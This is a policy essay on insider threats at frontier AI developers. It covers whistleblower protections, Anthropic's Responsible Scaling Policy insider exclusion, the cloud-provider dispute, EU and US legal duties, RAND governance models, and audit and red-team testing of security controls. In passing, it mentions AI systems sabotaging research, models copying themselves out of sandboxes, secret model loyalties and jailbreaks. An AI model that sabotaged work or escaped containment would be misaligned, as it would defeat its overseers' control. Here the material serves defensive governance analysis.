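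The EU whistleblower directive offers more protection. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employer that penalizes someone after they report has to show that it had another reason. People may go public if there is an imminent danger or if nobody has acted on their earlier report. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a researcher in Dublin, but probably not a colleague in San Francisco.

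The federal bill would fill much of the American gap, because it covers dangers as well as crimes. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a House plan would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The effect on SB 53's whistleblower provisions depends on the plan's final wording.

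### Keeping safety reports away from the security team

Without waiting for Congress, a company can send safety reports to someone outside the security team, such as an ombudsman who answers to independent directors, and bar investigators from searching the ombudsman's records. Filing a report should not make an employee immune from investigation, since a sincere critic may also be a thief. It should only keep the people she may be criticizing from controlling the inquiry.

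The ombudsman could check whether a suspect has recently filed a safety report, but intervening only in those cases would reveal who had reported. An independent reviewer should therefore examine every serious restriction and every proposed dismissal over sensitive information.

Staff also need to know what they may tell outside evaluators. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the fired researchers asked OpenAI to set this out "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are." Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to the Journal, Anthropic told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Employees can follow a rule like that without guessing. A company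 should also name an approved channel for messages, so that staff don't have to either use Signal or say nothing.

But a clear rule can still forbid the most important conversation. The OpenAI researchers were worried about architectures, which Anthropic's staff may not discuss with METR. An employee with that concern needs someone else who is allowed to hear it, such as a government agency or a director who receives technical advice. Staff may also hold back if their employer can read every message they send to an evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help with that.

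Independent review of dismissals would have been especially useful at OpenAI. A retired judge or outside lawyer could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the evidence, hear from the employees and report to the independent directors before the company decided. She could then say publicly whether the evidence supported the company's account without revealing any design. Ten such cases a year at 40 hours each would take 400 hours, a trivial burden compared with losing three researchers and the trust of their colleagues. The reviewer should have a fixed term and a fee that doesn't depend on her conclusions, and the employee should stay on full pay until she has finished.

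## Company commitments, legal duties and outside checks

An independent reviewer can tell the public whether one dismissal was justified, but outsiders have a much harder time learning whether a developer's whole insider threat program works, because publishing access lists and alarm thresholds would help a thief. Most of the public information about these programs comes from the companies' own promises in their safety frameworks, which tie protective measures to how dangerous a model could be. Anthropic's framework has led to a long argument about who counts as an insider.

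### Anthropic's 2025 exclusion

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The security measures aimed to protect the model's weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees."

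A footnote greatly narrowed the promise about employees. Anthropic would guard against "basic" insiders, meaning those with no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights. The footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who had such access or could request it, and anyone working for a state. The labels depended on a person's permissions rather than skill, so a junior engineer who could request an hour's access to one of these systems counted as sophisticated.

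Suppose that a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of them with access to those systems, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of turning to theft. A thief with access succeeds half the time and one without it 2 percent of the time. The expected numbers of successful thefts are

100 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05 by people with access, and

900 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.018 by everyone else.

On these invented numbers, the standard would leave out nearly three-quarters of the risk from employees.

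Anthropic made this change on May 14, 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. The earlier wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision.

The company gave separate reasons for its two main concerns. With weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. With models that automate AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require theft.

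Anthropic's argument about weapons doesn't address the possibility that a single thief could post the weights online, giving everyone a model without safeguards. This may be unlikely, since most thieves would probably rather sell the model or use it themselves. Some critics also inferred from the timing that the company could not meet the older wording, which is possible, but the timing alone isn't enough to show it.

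The exclusion limited what Anthropic promised, but the company may have done more. Its rule that a second person must approve access to weights applies to privileged staff too. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic also listed an insider threat program, decoy model weights, sweeps for listening devices and simulated insider attacks.

### The dispute over cloud providers

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by Oliver Habryka on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even the narrower promise. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' machines, so its weights can be no safer than those companies make them. Under the standard, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, with an executive's support, could get physical access to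 machines that hold the weights, and that Anthropic would probably not withstand the attack. He thought an attempt unlikely, with about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider one worth the risk within a year.

An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood "insiders", whom the policy excluded, to include people at partner companies with authorized access to the weights. He thought the standard covered cloud staff who could touch the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights, and that Anthropic was well protected against them. He added that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had checked its partners.

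Habryka estimated that a broad reading of the footnote would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the readers he asked expected 50 to 100. His narrower reading fits the text better, because Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and separately required itself to document how models would meet the standard on a partner's machines. The broad reading has some support, since CISA also counts vendors as insiders.

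It is unclear whether the weights were actually in danger. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its servers to keep its own staff out of customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that design. Habryka answered that a skilled team with unlimited physical access could still get in. RAND found in 2024 that protected graphics chips did not resist physical attacks, which gives his answer some support, but neither side had test results for the machines that hold Anthropic's weights.

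### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy had committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says in it that the company can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

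The strongest language about insiders is in the recommendations, which apply once AI systems could replace all of a developer's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or once automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. At that point, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO." Such restrictions would address the concern that executives could give a model a secret loyalty.

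Anthropic's own plan for the same point is narrower. The company will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behavior by human and AI insiders. Below that threshold, it promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic has removed the footnote about sophisticated insiders, but none of its own plans promise protection against theft by them.

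In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have the logs and the AI analysis in place by January 1, 2027, and to complete a "strong majority" of its listed security improvements by July 1. The company also thinks AI could plausibly automate research as early as the start of 2027, in which case some of the improvements could come months too late. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

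In May 2026, Anthropic postponed its deadline for a study of what its work would look like under extreme security, partly to free people for more urgent improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Most of the work had gone into measuring lost productivity, and the company had not focused on the corresponding physical security.

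Outside checks are limited. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but it must get an external review only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information a safety researcher would need. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can also request a review. The trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

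About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision on whether a Risk Report's assessment is adequate, so the chief executive helps judge controls that are meant to restrain executives.

Security measures can also reduce internal scrutiny. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who held its regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. This change protects sensitive details, but it means fewer people can notice a misleading omission.

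### What the other developers promise

The other developers' 2025 frameworks say less about insiders. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends security in line with RAND's levels: SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, so the framework effectively recommends protection against them only for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

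OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires security controls for models that OpenAI rates "High" or above. These include least privilege and regular third-party audits, so the framework is more specific than most about who checks the controls. It doesn't distinguish between insiders it covers and insiders it excludes. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

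Meta's February 2025 framework restricts a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk model to a small number of experts, with protections against theft. That reduces the number of insiders with access, though the framework sets no numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI claimed its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. An employee acting alone is a non-state actor, so the claim seems to include insiders. It is one of the boldest company claims, and xAI published no test results to support it.

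Ranking these companies by the wording of their promises could put them in the wrong order, because a company that defines its exclusions precisely, as Anthropic did, is easier to criticize than one that promises "appropriate" security for everything.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers who sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, and the list has to include insiders. The Code asks them to:

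- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them
- train staff to recognize and report insider threats
- run models in sandboxes that make it harder for the models to copy themselves out
- check training data for signs of tampering

These measures cover AI agents and tampering as well as theft by people. They also cover the privileged staff whom Anthropic's 2025 standard left out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these measures. Meta refused to sign but must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

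The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code leaves the details to developers, who may replace many of the measures with others that achieve the same goal. It also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties." A developer must follow its own published framework, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by following a weak plan, and the penalty gives it a reason to promise less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027,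 also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could examine a company's insider threat program. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

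### The SL5 draft and RAND's four models

None of these laws gives an auditor a detailed list to check a company against. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* could supply one for personnel. An auditor could check whether each person who holds model weights had the required interviews, renewed checks every 13 months and reported travel. The draft is voluntary, so a company might adopt these rules for a few dozen positions long before it could meet the whole standard.

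Someone also has to make companies follow a standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, sets out four models for doing this, based on a study of seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

| Model | How it checks companies | What happens if they fail | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
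|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Inspections, quarterly risk reports and government penetration tests | Penalties, suspended operations and public disclosure | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to the federal government | Outside assessors and regular scans | Loss of authorization | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Outside auditors and a public register | Loss of certification and public disclosure | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
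| Self-regulation with government help | No formal check | Market pressure only | Low | Low | Low |

In the first model, Congress would pass a law and a new institute in the Commerce Department would enforce it. The second would rely on the government's buying power, so it would not affect a developer willing to give up federal business. In the third, companies would help write the rules, so they might take the rules more seriously, but they would also have a reason to keep the requirements easy. The fourth could still help companies address insider threats because the government could share threat intelligence and give them access to its vetting programs.

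The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and nobody has tried the models on AI developers. Mitch and colleagues argue that the choice of model depends on how dangerous AI is and how well market incentives work, and they don't recommend one. For insider threats, the case against pure self-regulation is fairly strong, because a company bears only part of the harm from a stolen or altered AI model and customers can't see whether the company screens its administrators. SB 53 is slightly stricter than the fourth model, because companies still choose their own practices but the state can punish them for not keeping their commitments.

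### Testing a program without exposing it

A company can let an outsider see everything and still control what becomes public. Anthropic and METR have used this arrangement on other subjects. METR (2026) received non-public evidence for its review of the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR also saw confidential material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, where it concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The same arrangement would work for security, provided that the reviewers understand insider threats and the company can't veto their conclusions.

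An audit shows whether a company's controls operate as described. Suppose that an auditor draws 60 approvals for access to weights at random from a year's records and checks whether each had a real reason, an independent approver and an end date. If 5 percent of all approvals are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent.

The auditor should take the records directly from the system, since a manager who chooses the sample can leave out the embarrassing ones. Sampling often misses rare faults. If only one approval in 1,000 is faulty, the same audit will miss the problem about 94 percent of the time.

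A company can test whether its controls stop anyone by hiring a team, giving one member an ordinary engineer's account, and asking the team to move a file out of the network. The file should be as large as a real model but contain only random numbers, so nothing valuable can leak. Two or three senior people know about the exercise and can stop it, but the security analysts don't know, because the company is testing them too. A written authorization protects the testers if someone calls the police. The team should not offer bribes to real employees or punish anyone who makes a mistake, or the staff will learn to distrust both the testers and the security office.

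A few exercises can't establish a precise detection rate, so details of any attempts the analysts missed are probably more useful than a percentage. Those details should go to the company's board rather than the public.

Some measures are safe to publish, at least as ranges:

- the number of people who can read, copy or alter the weights
- the time it takes to revoke someone's access everywhere
- the time between a simulated theft and the first alert
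- the share of privileged actions that match an approved task

A thief gains little from knowing that between 50 and 100 people can read a model's weights. But the number is meaningless without a definition of who has access, as the argument over Anthropic's footnote showed. An auditor should count everyone with practical access, including administrators and cloud staff, and use the same rule at every company.

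Whether a revocation time is fast enough depends on how long it would take to copy the weights out over the network. Cutting off an account within an hour is excellent if copying would take days, but useless if it would take seven minutes. The slowest case matters more than the average, because one forgotten key can preserve access. A company that reports only its revocation time can also look better than it is, because that figure leaves out how long the access went unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident in which a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them for other purposes. Anthropic contained the access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks, and the company learned about it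 from an outside tip. No one took weights or customer data.

Evaluators who work inside a company can observe its controls over months, not just on a day the company has prepared for. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support such evaluators. Evaluators with an employee's access are insiders, so the company should limit their access and log what they open. Someone other than the people being evaluated should review those logs, because otherwise the company could use its insider threat program to monitor its critics.

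### Estimates of present security

No developer has published an independent test that would place it on RAND's scale. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, includes an appendix on the security of model weights, but the appendix is the company's own account and takes up about two of the report's more than 100 pages.

Other estimates are mostly informed guesses. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, placed its fictional leading developer at SL2 in early 2026 and had it working toward SL3. Similarly, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many real developers might already have reached ISL2. Both estimates suggest that protection against insiders is incomplete, since it starts only at the third level of each scale. But *AI 2027* is a story about the future, and the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had only one specialist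 in AI research.

The companies' own plans also suggest that their protection is not yet strong. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could automate research, and in October 2026 it was still planning major improvements for July 2027. OpenAI has reportedly moved engineers to security. A company with strong protection would have less reason to take such steps, although it might still improve a good program as threats grow.

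Even after a thorough audit, it would be hard to summarize a developer's security in one number. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company that met 39 of 40 requirements for SL3 would formally remain at SL2. It might be much safer than another SL2 company, or the missing requirement might be the one that would have stopped an insider.
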